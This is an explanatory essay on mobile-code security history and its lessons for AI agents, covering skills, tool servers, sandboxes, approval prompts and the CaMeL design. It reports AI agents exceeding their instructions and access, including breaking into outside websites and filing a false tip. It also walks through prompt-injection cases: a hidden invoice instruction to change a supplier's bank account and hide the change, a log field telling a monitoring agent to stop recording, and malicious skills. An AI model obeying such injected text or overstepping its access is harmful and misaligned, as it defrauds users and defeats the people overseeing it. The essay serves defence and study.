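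Their example is an agent that looks for signs of a break-in. It leaves a trusted computer, lists the processes running on a suspect machine, and returns to store the list in a protected database. The agent keeps both machines' addresses in its memory. An attacker who controls the suspect machine swaps the addresses, resets the agent to the beginning of its task, and sends it home. The agent now lists the trusted computer's processes and delivers that list to the attacker, although nobody has changed its signed code.

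With state appraisal, the agent carries a function that checks its state, and the author signs this function along with the rest of the code. Each host runs the function before deciding which privileges to grant the agent. For Alice's shopping agent, the function could allow a reservation for up to four seats and refuse all privileges for more. The second airline would run it and reject the order for 100.

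The function can catch only states that its author knew to be wrong. If the second airline raises a competitor's fare from $310 to $350, the function misses the change because both fares are plausible. State appraisal is therefore better at protecting the next host from a corrupted agent than at protecting Alice from a dishonest airline.

### Logs, deadlines and hidden keys

*Mobile Agents and Security*, a 1998 book edited by Giovanni Vigna, collected several proposals for achieving the goals that had looked impossible. Vigna's own proposal, execution traces, was meant to detect cheating afterwards. The host logs the instructions it executes and any values the agent receives from outside. It then signs a hash of this log and a hash of the agent's final state. If Alice becomes suspicious, she requests the log and runs the agent again with the same outside values. If the first airline had changed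 two seats to 100, her run would end with two, and the airline's signature on the result with 100 would be evidence against it.

Vigna's method requires Alice to suspect something before she checks a log, and hosts have to store logs that may be very long. She also can't detect a false fare from the log, because the agent would have processed it correctly. The method doesn't keep her price limit private.

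Fritz Hohl tried to protect the agent for a limited time. He wanted attackers to need longer to understand the program than its secrets stayed useful. Before each trip, a tool rewrites the program in a confusing form and gives it an expiry date. After that date, other hosts refuse the agent and any electronic money it carries becomes worthless. But nobody could reliably say how long an attacker would need. A host could also learn Alice's limit without understanding the code, by running copies of the agent with different fares and seeing which fares it accepted.

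James Riordan and Bruce Schneier proposed agents that are partly encrypted and don't carry the decryption key. The key is computed from something the agent may find on a host, such as a phrase in a database. The agent carries only a hash of the phrase. It hashes each phrase it finds, and when the hashes match, it computes the key from that phrase. Until then, a host that reads the whole agent can't tell what the agent is looking for.

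This works only if the phrase is hard to guess, since a host can hash every city name in seconds. Once the agent finds the phrase, the host can read the rest too. Attackers also used the idea. Gauss, spyware that Kaspersky described in 2012, contained a section that only a computer with a particular configuration could decrypt. Kaspersky failed to decrypt it and asked the public for help.

### Computing with an encrypted function

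Sander and Tschudin (1998) challenged the belief that only special hardware could keep a program's computation private. In their method, the host runs a program without learning which function it computes. They showed how to do this for polynomials.

Suppose Alice rates flights by the hours spent waiting between connections, x, with the secret formula

f(x) = 3x² + 2x + 4.

She encrypts a number m as the remainder when 7ᵐ is divided by 101, and keeps the 7 secret. Her three coefficients 3, 2 and 4 become 40, 49 and 78. The agent carries these three numbers and the 101. Multiplying two encrypted numbers adds the numbers inside them, and raising one to a power multiplies the number inside. The airline can therefore evaluate the formula for a two-hour wait:

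40⁴ × 49² × 78 = 84 (remainder after division by 101).

The exponents are x² = 4 and x = 2. Alice receives 84 and looks for the power of 7 that leaves this remainder. The exponent is 20, which is f(2). The airline has done the calculation without seeing her coefficients or the result. Anyone could break this toy version by trying different bases, so a real scheme needs much larger numbers and adds randomness to each encryption.

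Because the result is encrypted, the agent has to take it home before acting on it, so it can't, for instance, book any flight that scores below 25 while it is at the airline. *Future Directions for Mobile-Agent Research* (Kotz, Gray and Rus, 2002) reported that the approach still worked only for certain classes of polynomials, not for general programs.

Sander and Tschudin also described a way for an agent to sign its output without giving the host a reusable key. Kotzanikolaou, Burmester and Chrissikopoulos built a version from RSA in 2000. Alice computes a hash, h, of her conditions, such as two seats for at most $400. She then uses her private key d and public number n to compute k, the remainder when hᵈ is divided by n. The agent carries h and k, but not d. The airline turns its offer into a number, x, and computes hˣ and kˣ. Since kˣ = (hˣ)ᵈ, kˣ is Alice's signature on hˣ. Anyone can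 verify the signature and check the offer against her conditions. The airline can't sign an order for 100 seats in her name, but it can still read her price limit.

### What cryptography and hardware have added

An ideal obfuscator would rewrite a program so that reading it reveals no more than running it does. Hohl had hoped to achieve this for a limited time. In 2001 Boaz Barak and six colleagues proved that no tool can achieve it for every program. Their proof uses two programs, C and D. C returns a secret value b if its input is another secret value, a, and returns 0 otherwise. D takes a program as input and returns 1 if that program returns b when given a.

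Someone who can only run C and D can't realistically guess a, so C looks like a program that always returns 0. But someone who has C's code can give it to D and get 1, even if the code is scrambled, because scrambled code must still work like the original. Barak and colleagues combined the two into a single program that cannot be obfuscated in this sense. Their proof doesn't rule out obfuscating particular programs, or a weaker kind of obfuscation that cryptographers have since constructed. The known constructions are still far too slow for ordinary software.

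In 2009 Craig Gentry constructed the first fully homomorphic encryption scheme, which allows any computation on encrypted data. A program can itself be part of that data, so Sander and Tschudin's method is no longer limited to polynomials. As of 2026, homomorphic encryption is practical for narrow tasks. Since 2024, for example, iPhones have used it to look up landmarks in photos without revealing the query to Apple's servers. For general programs it is still at least thousands of times slower than ordinary computation, and the host still can't act on the result because it can't read it.

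Cryptographers have also found a way for a host to prove that it ran a given program correctly on given inputs. The proof is short, and Alice can verify it without repeating the computation. This achieves one of the goals that Farmer and colleagues called impossible, although producing the proof takes far more work than running the program. A host can still give the program false inputs or refuse to run it.

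Trusted hardware is much faster. Karjoth and colleagues had called it the only way to prevent tampering. Processors from Intel and AMD can now run a program in a protected area, encrypting its memory so the machine's operating system can't read it. The processor also signs a hash of the program it has loaded, using a key built into the chip. Alice checks this signature, called an attestation, before sending her price limit to the protected program. Cloud companies sell this as confidential computing, and it can protect AI agents that run on other people's machines.

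Alice now has to trust the chip's manufacturer and design instead of the airline. In October 2025 researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack on recent Intel and AMD server processors. With equipment costing under $1,000, they recorded the traffic between processor and memory and extracted secret keys, including Intel attestation keys. An attacker with such a key can make an unprotected machine look protected. Intel and AMD say these features aren't meant to stop physical attacks of this kind. That may be reasonable in a guarded data centre, but the owner of a malicious host has physical access to the machine.

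### Why mobile agents did not spread

Telescript was off the market by 2000. Gray and colleagues attribute this largely to Java's rapid spread, but acknowledge that mobile agents in general were not widely used. Felmetsger and Vigna later blamed that limited use mostly on security. Claessens, Preneel and Vandewalle, in *(How) Can Mobile Agents Do Secure Electronic Transactions on Untrusted Hosts?*, judged untrusted hosts the hardest security problem.

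Protecting hosts from visiting programs is easier than protecting the programs from their hosts, but even that often went badly. Fischmeister, Vigna and Kemmerer attacked test installations of three systems in *Evaluating the Security Of Three Java-Based Mobile Agent Systems*. In Aglets, a visiting agent could rewrite the host's security policy because the security manager did not check changes to it. In Jumping Beans, a commercial system, an agent could give up all access privileges to itself, and then even the controlling server could not remove it. The agent came back after reboots until someone deleted its files by hand.

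The rival explanation is that ordinary calls between clients and servers were good enough. A 1995 IBM report by Chess, Harrison and Kershenbaum supports both explanations. It called security a severe concern, but also found almost nothing that only mobile agents could do. It still favoured agents because one mechanism offered many separate advantages. *Re: Mobile agents: are they a good idea?*, a reply by Steven Majewski of the University of Virginia, predicted that the security objection would fade. It argued that people were already downloading programs they had not read, so the Internet would need safe languages anyway, and mobile agents could then use them.

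Java soon supplied such a language, though an imperfect one, and millions of people ran applets, but few ran mobile agents. In *Mobile agent applications*, a 1999 exchange in the "Trend Wars" column edited by Milojicic, Charles Petrie of Stanford pointed out that people accepted the risk of Word macros because macros were useful. He thought nobody had given computer owners a similar reason to let in what was "essentially a virus".

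Some builders of mobile-agent systems largely agreed. David Kotz of Dartmouth said there was no application that only agents made possible, and asked why he should let strangers use his computer to calculate digits of pi. His group had invited organisations around the world to host one another's agents, and only five people had joined. Danny Lange, who had invented Aglets, said he would not develop it again. Dag Johansen, who worked on a Norwegian and American system called Tacoma, still considered security the main problem and protecting the agent the hardest part. But his group had also found that most of its useful agents made a single trip to one server. Such agents are close to remote evaluation, which doesn't need the machinery for moving from host to host.

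The Dartmouth group also measured the advantage in speed. In its first tests, a laptop ran a series of queries on a document database on another machine, either one call at a time or by sending an agent. On connections of 1 megabit per second or less, the agent finished first once the task needed more than six or seven queries. At 10 megabits, the agent finished first only when the task needed more than 15 queries, even with the fastest way of reaching the database. With the slowest way, it never finished first, because passing messages between programs on one machine took longer than calling across the network.

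*D'Agents* (Gray, Cybenko and colleagues, 2001) reports tests with up to 20 clients at once. Each query produced 60 documents, of which the user wanted 5% or 20%. An ordinary client downloaded all 60 and discarded the unwanted ones, while an agent selected the wanted ones on the server. On a 10-megabit network, ten ordinary clients overloaded the network, but 20 agents still finished each query within two seconds. On a 100-megabit network, the ordinary clients were faster, because sending the unwanted documents took less time than running the agent.

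These tests assumed that the server had no function for the exact selection the user wanted. The group acknowledged that an ordinary call to such a function would always have been faster. Agents therefore helped most when networks were slow and servers inflexible. Networks became faster, and companies added functions for common requests.

Companies' internal networks help separate the two explanations, because one organisation owns all the hosts and the malicious-host problem mostly disappears. Kotz and colleagues argued that many applications could run safely in such networks with existing security. If security had been the main obstacle, mobile agents should have done well inside companies. They had some use there, for example in network management, but never became a common way to build software.

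Security matters more in explaining what happened to the open marketplace that General Magic had imagined, where competing sellers would run their customers' agents. Even there, ordinary calls were good enough, and they also kept sensitive information away from the sellers. A fare-comparison website, for example, asks each airline for its prices and compares them on its own computer. The airlines never receive the customer's price limit or a competitor's fares, so they can't read or alter them.

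## In what ways is an AI agent like a visiting program?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools and running code. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a model plus a harness, the ordinary software that passes text to the model and carries out the actions the model requests. Most agents work like a fare-comparison website, which sends requests to other computers but runs its program on its own. When Alice's agent books a flight, neither the model nor the harness moves to the airline's computer, so it isn't a mobile agent in the 1990s sense. But it does load strangers' instructions, and it uses Alice's authority on machines that belong to other people.

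### Who visits whom

The word "agent" blurs three relations, each with its own host and visitor:

| Relation | Host | Visitor | Nearest older case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody else's skill or tool enters the agent's environment | The harness and the computer it runs on | The skill or tool | An applet or ActiveX control |
| The agent acts in its user's accounts | The user's computer and services such as her e-mail provider | The agent | The viewer that deleted Alice's thesis |
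| The agent calls another organisation's service | The service, and then the agent when the reply arrives | The request, and then the reply | A database query sent to a server |

Skills are mobile code in the strict sense. An agent working in Alice's accounts fits the definition less well, because the model often runs on its maker's computers and only its decisions reach her machine. Those decisions take effect with all her rights, as the viewer's actions did.

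When an agent calls an outside service, both sides can be visitors. In *NANDA Adaptive Resolver*, Zinky, Seshadri and colleagues (2025) contrast this with ordinary clients and servers, since two agents may both be active and negotiate how each will be used and whom to trust. A fare-comparison website treats an airline's reply as a list of numbers, but an agent's model reads it as text that can change what the agent does next.

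### What a skill contains

An agent skill is a package of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads to do a task. Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025 and released it as an open standard that December. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that several dozen agent products have adopted it.

The only required file is SKILL.md. It begins with the skill's name and a short description, and the rest is ordinary prose, which might tell the agent to extract the text of a PDF file with a script named extract.py. The package can also contain scripts, templates and further instructions. The agent loads all this in stages:

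1. When a session starts, the harness puts the name and description of every installed skill into the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's request.
2. If the model judges that a description fits the request, it reads the rest of SKILL.md.
3. It then reads other files or runs scripts as the instructions direct. It sees a script's output but normally not its source code.

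A skill can influence the agent before anyone uses it, because its description is already in the prompt. Honest authors use this too. In *@Skills*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2026) found descriptions padded with orders to the model, such as an order to read the skill before opening a file. They estimate that an agent can reliably choose among fewer than a hundred installed skills, so skill authors compete for its attention. Since honest descriptions also give the model orders, a malicious one that does so would not stand out.

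People have a good reason to accept skills from others. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, cite a benchmark in which curated skills raised agents' success rate by an average of 16.2 percentage points, while skills the agents wrote themselves lowered it by 1.3 points.

### One approval

Alice reads a skill's description and approves the actions it declares, but the standard doesn't require the harness to confine the skill to those actions. Unless the harness adds its own limits, the skill can do anything the agent can do on her computer, whether or not the skill declared it. That includes reading files, running programs and using the network.

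In December 2025, researchers at the security company Cato Networks demonstrated a skill for AI agents that converted images to GIF files. Its script also downloaded and ran ransomware that encrypted the user's files, while returning only harmless output to the agent.

A skill's author can list the tools it may use. Li and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude Code checks this list when authorising tools, but the company's Agent SDK ignores it. A user who relies on the list may therefore be worse off than one who has no list.

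Alice's approval also covers every later session, even if the author, or someone who has taken over the author's account, changes the instructions. The skills standard ties approval only to the skill's identity, whereas Authenticode tied each signature to the exact contents of a file.

A tool server is a program that offers an agent operations such as searching a database. Most use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024 so that developers would not have to connect every AI application to every tool separately. The model calls a named operation with values of specified types, which is more orderly than following instructions written in prose. But the server may run on the user's computer with the user's rights, and nobody has to review it before publication. In July 2026, eight of the eleven coding agents that Barbaste and colleagues examined supported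 MCP, and nine supported skills.

ChatGPT plugins, which OpenAI offered from 2023, were an earlier and stricter design. They ran on their providers' servers, could perform only the operations they declared, and had to pass a review. Few developers or users adopted them, partly because plugins took programming skill to write and could not express long procedures. OpenAI shut them down in April 2024.

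### What the marketplaces let through

Yin and colleagues crawled GitHub in July 2026 and found 56,804 skills in 1,133 repositories. Marketplaces that gather skills from many sources hold hundreds of thousands, and the major ones require no security review. ClawHub, the main marketplace for the agent OpenClaw, accepted skills from any account more than a week old.

Li and colleagues cite a January 2026 scan that found at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of 42,447 skills. Far fewer skills seem to be deliberately harmful. *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that checked how 98,380 skills behaved and confirmed 157 as malicious, or about one in 630. But the proportion depends heavily on the marketplace and the date. In the ClawHavoc campaign, which came to light in February 2026, twelve accounts put at least 1,184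 malicious skills on ClawHub, and one account published 677 of them.

A low proportion of malicious skills is less reassuring because people don't choose skills at random. Attackers inflate download counts and ratings, and one ClawHavoc skill reached the top of its category. In July 2026, a malicious skill on another marketplace was installed more than 1.7 million times and stole passwords and keys from developers' machines. The hosting sites removed it within twelve hours of hearing about it, but copies remained on other sites and on users' computers. The faulty ActiveX control IntraApp had been hard to withdraw for much the same reason.

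Inspecting the package may not help either. In June 2026 the company Air Security submitted a skill to a public repository, whose maintainers reviewed and accepted it. Its files contained nothing malicious, but they directed agents to a documentation page that Air Security controlled, where the researchers later put their attack. Every scanner that examined the skill passed it, and the researchers gained control of more than 26,000 agents. They also found that 17,822 of 142,836 published skills, about one in eight, relied on outside instructions that could change in the same way.

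Companies don't necessarily catch the harmful skills that marketplaces miss. Yang and colleagues, some of whom work for the toll-road operator Transurban, report that engineers copy skills from marketplaces, public repositories and each other, usually without review, and trust them like the project's own source code. In their tests, two coding agents usually followed harmful commands hidden in skills, and very rarely recognised the danger and refused.

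### Text that acts as a program

In prompt injection, an AI agent finds text in material it is reading and follows it as if it were an instruction. Applets had no equivalent. An applet arrived as bytecode in a class file, so the browser could recognize it as a program and verify it before running it. A skill arrives as a package that someone chose to install, but an injected instruction can arrive in any e-mail, web page or search result.

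In an ordinary mail program P, an e-mail e is data. The program computes P(e), and nothing in a plain text message should change P. A model M instead receives Alice's request r, a skill s and the e-mail e joined into one text:

output = M(r + s + e).

The harness can label the three parts, but the labels are also input to the model. Training makes the model likely to treat each part as labeled, but cannot guarantee it.

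Prompt injection is usually compared to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and a badly written site runs them. Developers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's values to the database separately, so that it never interprets a value as a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), points out that a language model has no such separation and recommends treating it as an "inherently confusable deputy". According to ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*, the agency thinks that developers may never be able to stop prompt injection as completely as SQL injection.

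Word macros and PostScript files had already mixed programs with documents. A mail filter can remove the macros from a Word file and leave the text, because a fixed grammar determines which parts are macros. There is no such grammar for identifying the sentences that might influence a model, and since any sentence might, a filter that removed them all would have to remove the whole text.

Text in a server's log can act as instructions to an AI agent. In Clubic's *Une phrase cachée dans un mail suffit à manipuler une IA*, Adrien Merveille of the security company Check Point describes a business that used AI agents to look for attacks in its logs. Attackers wrote an instruction into a free-text field of their web requests, telling the agent to stop recording traffic from their address for ten minutes, and the agent did so. An older log analyser would not normally have treated that field as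 a command. This is one expert's account of an unnamed company.

Systems with several agents have the same difficulty. In *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) contrast the blurry boundary between trusted and untrusted content in these systems with the isolation that browsers provide.

### An invoice in Alice's mail

Suppose Alice's assistant can read her mail and edit the list of suppliers she pays. She asks it to summarise the morning's messages.

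1. The harness gives the model its standing instructions, a list of tools and Alice's request.
2. The model asks to read the new mail. The mail service sees Alice's credentials and allows it.
3. One message looks like an invoice from Birch Software. Below the signature, in white letters on a white background, it tells AI assistants to update Birch's bank account number and leave this out of the summary.
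4. The harness passes the whole message to the model, including the part that Alice can't see.
5. If the model follows the hidden text, it asks to change the account number. The supplier list belongs to Alice, so the system allows this too.
6. Alice reads that Birch has sent an invoice. She pays it, and the money goes to the attacker.

The system receives the request

allow(Alice, assistant, change, supplier list).

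It would receive the same request if Birch had really moved its account and Alice had asked the assistant to update it. Tymshare's compiler had this problem with its statistics file.

Attackers already hide instructions in real e-mails. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda found phishing e-mails designed to manipulate both people and AI assistants, though this doesn't establish how often they work. When Salt Labs tested the agent Manus by sending it hidden instructions, Manus began to follow them and stopped only when a safety mechanism intervened, according to TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email*.

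CHRISTMA EXEC could run only if its recipients saved a file and ran it, but a message can influence Alice's assistant as soon as the assistant reads it. Borenstein's "active mail" was a special kind of message, whereas any message an AI assistant reads can act in a similar way.

A perfect separation of instructions from data would leave part of the problem unsolved. The attacker could write, in plain view, that Birch has a new account number. An assistant that treated this only as information might still repeat it to Alice as a fact.

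### Chess's assumptions, again

Chess listed twelve assumptions that mobile code had overturned. Most of them fail for AI agents too, but a few hold up better than they did for applets:

| Older assumption | Verdict | With AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Each action traces to a person who intends it | Fails in a new way | Perhaps nobody intended the action, not even an attacker |
| The action and the user's rights settle whether to permit it | Fails again | Alice may edit her supplier list, so the forged change succeeds |
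| Only people known to the system run programs on it | Fails in a new way | Anyone who can send Alice an e-mail can supply instructions |
| Each user has one security domain | Fails again | Summarising mail and paying bills call for different rights |
| Single-user machines need no security | Fails again | An agent on a private laptop may reach its owner's bank |
| Nearly all programs come from identifiable, trusted sources | Holds for most agents, fails again for skills | Alice knows which company made her agent, but perhaps not who wrote its skills |
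| Law and custom restrain a program's users from acting against its maker | Mostly holds | Users of a hosted model are customers who have accepted its terms, though anyone can run an open model |
| Serious threats come from attackers running programs | Fails again | Alice's own agent carries out the attack |
| Programs rarely cross administrative boundaries, and only when people send them | Fails in a new way | Any text that crosses can act as a program |
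| A running program stays on one machine | Mostly holds | The agent usually sends requests instead of moving |
| A program runs on one operating system | Fails again | The same SKILL.md works in many products |
| The operating system provides the security | Fails again | The same skill runs in a sandbox in one product and with all the user's rights in another |

The assumption that someone intends the harm fails most completely for AI agents. Somebody wrote the instruction that deleted Alice's thesis, and somebody wrote CHRISTMA EXEC, even if the friend who passed it on meant no harm. But when an agent misreads a request and deletes the wrong folder, nobody intended the deletion. The deterrence that Authenticode's defenders counted on has little effect when both the signer, a reputable company, and the user wanted the agent to behave.

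### Where the likeness stops

Alice didn't know who made most of the applets she ran. She usually knows who made her agent, but the maker can't tell her exactly what it will do. A patient reviewer can read an applet's bytecode and find every place where it opens a file. Reading an agent's code doesn't show which files it will open, because the harness carries out any permitted action the model outputs. The model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers set in training, and nobody can yet read them as a program.

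An agent can also reach its goal by a route that nobody foresaw. A hostile applet could try one forbidden operation after another, but its programmer had to write each attempt, whereas an agent can invent new ones when it meets an obstacle. *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella calls for 'emergency brake' on advanced AI* (Mijares Torres, 2026) mentions several break-ins to outside websites by AI models and an Anthropic model that submitted a false tip in a murder case. In July 2026, more than a thousand of OpenAI's agents together broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, according to Financial Express' *'Insider risks': Microsoft CEO demands kill switch mechanism for advanced AI models*.

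Agents also need much more access than applets did. An applet could draw a calendar or run a game without opening any files, so it could work in a strict sandbox, but an assistant has to open Alice's mail to sort it. TechRadar cites a 2026 report by the venture-capital firm Menlo Ventures in which 36% of consumers had given agents access to their e-mail, 33% to their web browsers and 20% to financial accounts. Each of these permissions is useful, but it also increases what a hijacked agent can do.

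### Visitor or insider?

These differences have led some people to compare agents with employees instead of visitors. In an essay published on 10 October 2026, "Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era", Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued that companies should treat powerful models as possible insider threats. He reasoned that any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or be compromised, even without malice. Microsoft's *Beware of double agents* (2025) had warned that some agents at work might turn into double agents, though it also advised companies to treat AI as a teammate and not a threat.

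The two comparisons lead to different decisions about Alice's invoice. If the assistant is a visitor, it gets only what its task needs, and summarising mail doesn't require the right to edit suppliers. If it is an insider, it may have that right because bookkeeping is part of its job. The company then has to check important changes independently, keep records and be able to suspend the assistant. NDTV Profit's *'AI Models Must Be Governed Like Insider Threats'* (2026) lists seven principles from the essay, including controls that the model can't override and a second model or other mechanism to verify high-impact actions. Business Standard's *Satya Nadella warns of AI insider risks, seeks stronger safety controls* gives the example of a model that may recommend a transaction but not carry it out.

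The insider comparison explains why even an honest agent from a reputable maker needs watching, which can be easy to miss when the visitor model is built around hostile strangers. It also fits the access that agents have. But it makes agents sound more like people than they are. Unlike an employee, an agent has no career to lose and can't go to prison. Employees also differ from one another, whereas thousands of companies may use copies of the same model, so a message that fools one copy has a good chance of fooling the others.

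Nadella's version avoids much of this difficulty because it doesn't rely on the insider's loyalty. He tells companies to assume from the start that a model is compromised, which is close to how a browser treats an applet. Asianet Newsable's *Microsoft's Satya Nadella Warns AI Is Becoming An 'Insider Risk'* quotes him as saying that the most trustworthy system will be the one that lets people "trust the model the least". His advice also puts much of the work on the companies that use AI, and Microsoft sells them models and infrastructure.

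Skills, tool servers and incoming text can be treated like visiting programs, because they come from outside and may be from anyone. The agent itself does the work of an insider, but nobody can yet vouch for its behaviour well enough to trust it as one.

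## Which of the old defences work for AI agents?

Makers of AI agents have reused most of the defences that engineers built for mobile code. Coding agents provide the best evidence of how well this works, because they run commands on their users' computers and their makers publish the limits and some measurements.

### Sandboxes

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and Anthropic's Claude Code can both confine the commands that the model runs. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* and Anthropic's sandbox documentation for Claude Code give these defaults:

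| | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox at first use | On | Off until the user or an administrator turns it on |
| Where commands may write | The project folder and temporary folders | The same, plus any folders the user has added |
| Network | Off | The list of allowed hosts starts empty |
| When a command needs more | Codex asks the user, or a reviewer model if the user has chosen one | Claude Code asks the user or, in "auto mode", a second model |

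The operating system enforces these limits, so they hold whatever the model decides to do. They also cover any program that a command starts.

By default, a sandboxed command in Claude Code can read almost every file on the computer, including those that hold passwords and keys. The sandbox covers only shell commands. The agent's own tools for reading and editing files follow separate rules, and tool servers on the user's machine run with all the user's rights. If the sandbox cannot start, Claude Code runs commands without it unless it is set to quit instead.

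Some details show that the designers knew about the older failures. Claude Code's sandbox stops commands from changing the files that hold its settings and skills, because a command that could edit them could give itself more access. IBM's Aglets did not protect its security policy from this kind of edit.

Codex users can also allow some hosts and block the rest. OpenAI warns that this setup is open to an attack much like the one the Princeton team used against Java in 1996. Codex looks up a host's address first and refuses names that lead to a private network, but a hostile name server can return one address for this check and another when the connection opens. According to OpenAI, preventing this completely would require tying the connection to a fixed numeric address. Sun repaired the applet rule in essentially the same way.

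Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains why an agent needs limits on both files and the network. An agent with unrestricted network access can leak the user's keys, and one that can change any file can escape the sandbox and reach the network. The limits also have to be set up correctly. Anthropic disclosed in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that misconfigured test environments had let its models reach real systems.

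Even a correctly configured sandbox cannot control what happens to information within the limits. Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, describe an agent that may read a private file and may also contact a language model in the cloud. Suppose Alice's agent reads a file of customer passwords in her project folder and includes it in its next message to the model. The sandbox receives two requests:

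allow(agent, read, passwords.txt)

allow(agent, connect, model server)

It grants both requests, because the agent needs to read the project and contact its model to do any work. The leak happens between the two requests, when the agent copies data from one to the other in its own memory. Containers and WebAssembly have the same limitation. This is Lampson's confinement problem, and Birch's calendar was another case of it.

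### Signatures on written instructions

Skills spread with few of the checks that older software collections have. According to *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026), developers publish skills without lock files, which fix the exact version of every component, or the automatic checks that keep out versions with known flaws.

*Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) proposes, as future work, a signing system modelled on Sigstore, a service for signing open-source software. Its three parts match three earlier failures of code signing:

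- Authors would sign by logging in to an existing account, so they would have no long-lived private key for a thief to steal, as the makers of Stuxnet almost certainly did.
- A public log would list every publication. A company could then discover a skill published in its name, whereas Microsoft had to wait for VeriSign to report the false certificates of 2001.
- Each package would carry evidence of how its publisher built it, which might expose tampering like that at SolarWinds.

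Signing would also fix a weakness in the skills standard, which ties a user's approval only to the skill's identity. If the approval covered a hash of the files, an attacker who took over the author's account could not change the instructions without triggering a new approval request.

A hash, however, shows only whether two packages are identical. It changes whether the author corrects a spelling mistake or an attacker alters the package. *The Decomposition Is the Fingerprint* (2026) proposes separate fingerprints for a skill's instructions, code and tool declarations, designed so that similar versions have similar fingerprints. This could help someone find copies of a known malicious skill. Similarity is weaker evidence that an update is safe, since an attacker may need to change only one sentence to make a skill malicious.

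A signature also proves less about what written instructions will do than about what machine code will do. It fixes the skill's text, but not the model, the user's request or anything else the agent reads. The same signed file can have a different effect after a model update, or when the agent reads a hostile e-mail in the same session. Air Security's skill could have carried a valid signature, because the attack was on a web page outside the package.

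*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) accepts this limit. It treats a signed skill as untrusted until someone has verified that the skill's behaviour matches its manifest, the list of what it needs. Until then, a person must approve every irreversible action. After verification, only actions outside the manifest need approval. This is a sensible reading of a signature, close to Felten's view that a signature shows an endorsement. But the scheme relies on people to examine the requests for approval.

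Agents can have signed identities too. The Agent2Agent protocol, which Google introduced in 2025, lets an agent publish a signed description of itself. This helps a service recognise an impostor, but a genuine agent can still misuse its access. Tran, Dhesi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* that access systems based on identity typically check who a requester is and then apply fixed permissions, without considering why the agent needs the data or where it will send it. An AI travel agent with a valid identity could read a traveller's medical notes to arrange a wheelchair and then pass them all to a restaurant.

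### Approval prompts

Agents ask for approval much more often than ActiveX did, because they can ask before every command. The best figures come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which reports that users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. That alone doesn't prove that users were careless, since most of the commands were probably safe.

Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company for what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. These results support Sibert's informal claim from the 1990s that hardly anyone thinks before answering "OK". The testers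 worked in an environment built for the study, where a mistake had no consequences for them, so people may take more care with their own files.

One remedy is to ask users for permission less often. Anthropic reported in 2025 that sandboxing had reduced permission prompts by 84% among its own staff, because commands inside the sandbox could run without approval. Another remedy is to have a second model decide in the user's place. In auto mode, a classifier reviews the agent's actions and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment.

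Anthropic was testing its own product, and some of its other comparisons are weaker. Among real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users were not randomly assigned to the two modes, and a model graded the harm.

The classifier also misses some actions it should block. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, cites an earlier Anthropic benchmark in which the classifier blocked 0.4% of actions in ordinary use and missed 17% of "overeager" ones, where the agent had gone beyond its instructions. When the safety company Apollo Research inserted attacks into records of real coding work, the classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it.

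In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, 72 prompt-injection attacks, each tried ten times, all failed against three Claude models in auto mode. But on average only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with permission checks off, so the test provides little evidence of how well the classifier works. The difference was larger in OpenAI's results, where attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19% of the time with full access and 5.8% with Codex's reviewer model.

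Simon Willison, the programmer who named prompt injection, objects to this whole approach. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), he writes that "in application security 99% is a failing grade", because an attacker can keep looking for the 1% that gets through. His objection applies most strongly when there is a deliberate attacker. When an agent deletes the wrong folder by mistake, nobody is searching for what the classifier misses, and catching 89% of such mistakes is a large improvement on catching 14%.

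### CaMeL

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, describes CaMeL, which applies the ideas of capability systems to prompt injection. CaMeL builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to use two language models. A privileged model can call tools but never reads untrusted text, and a quarantined model reads untrusted text but cannot call tools.

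Suppose Alice asks her assistant to find Bob's address in her latest e-mail and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. CaMeL handles the request as follows:

1. The privileged model sees Alice's request, but not the e-mail. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. In simplified form:

   message = latest_email()

   address = extract("Bob's address", message)

   send(to = address, text = "Reminder: we meet tomorrow")

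2. An interpreter runs the first line. It labels *message* as untrusted, because anyone could have written the e-mail.
3. For the second line, the quarantined model reads the message and returns an e-mail address. The interpreter accepts nothing else in its place.
4. The interpreter labels *address* as untrusted too, because it came from *message*.
5. Before sending, the interpreter checks its policy, which allows a message only to a trusted recipient. If the address is already on Alice's list, the reminder goes out. Otherwise, CaMeL can ask her to approve it.

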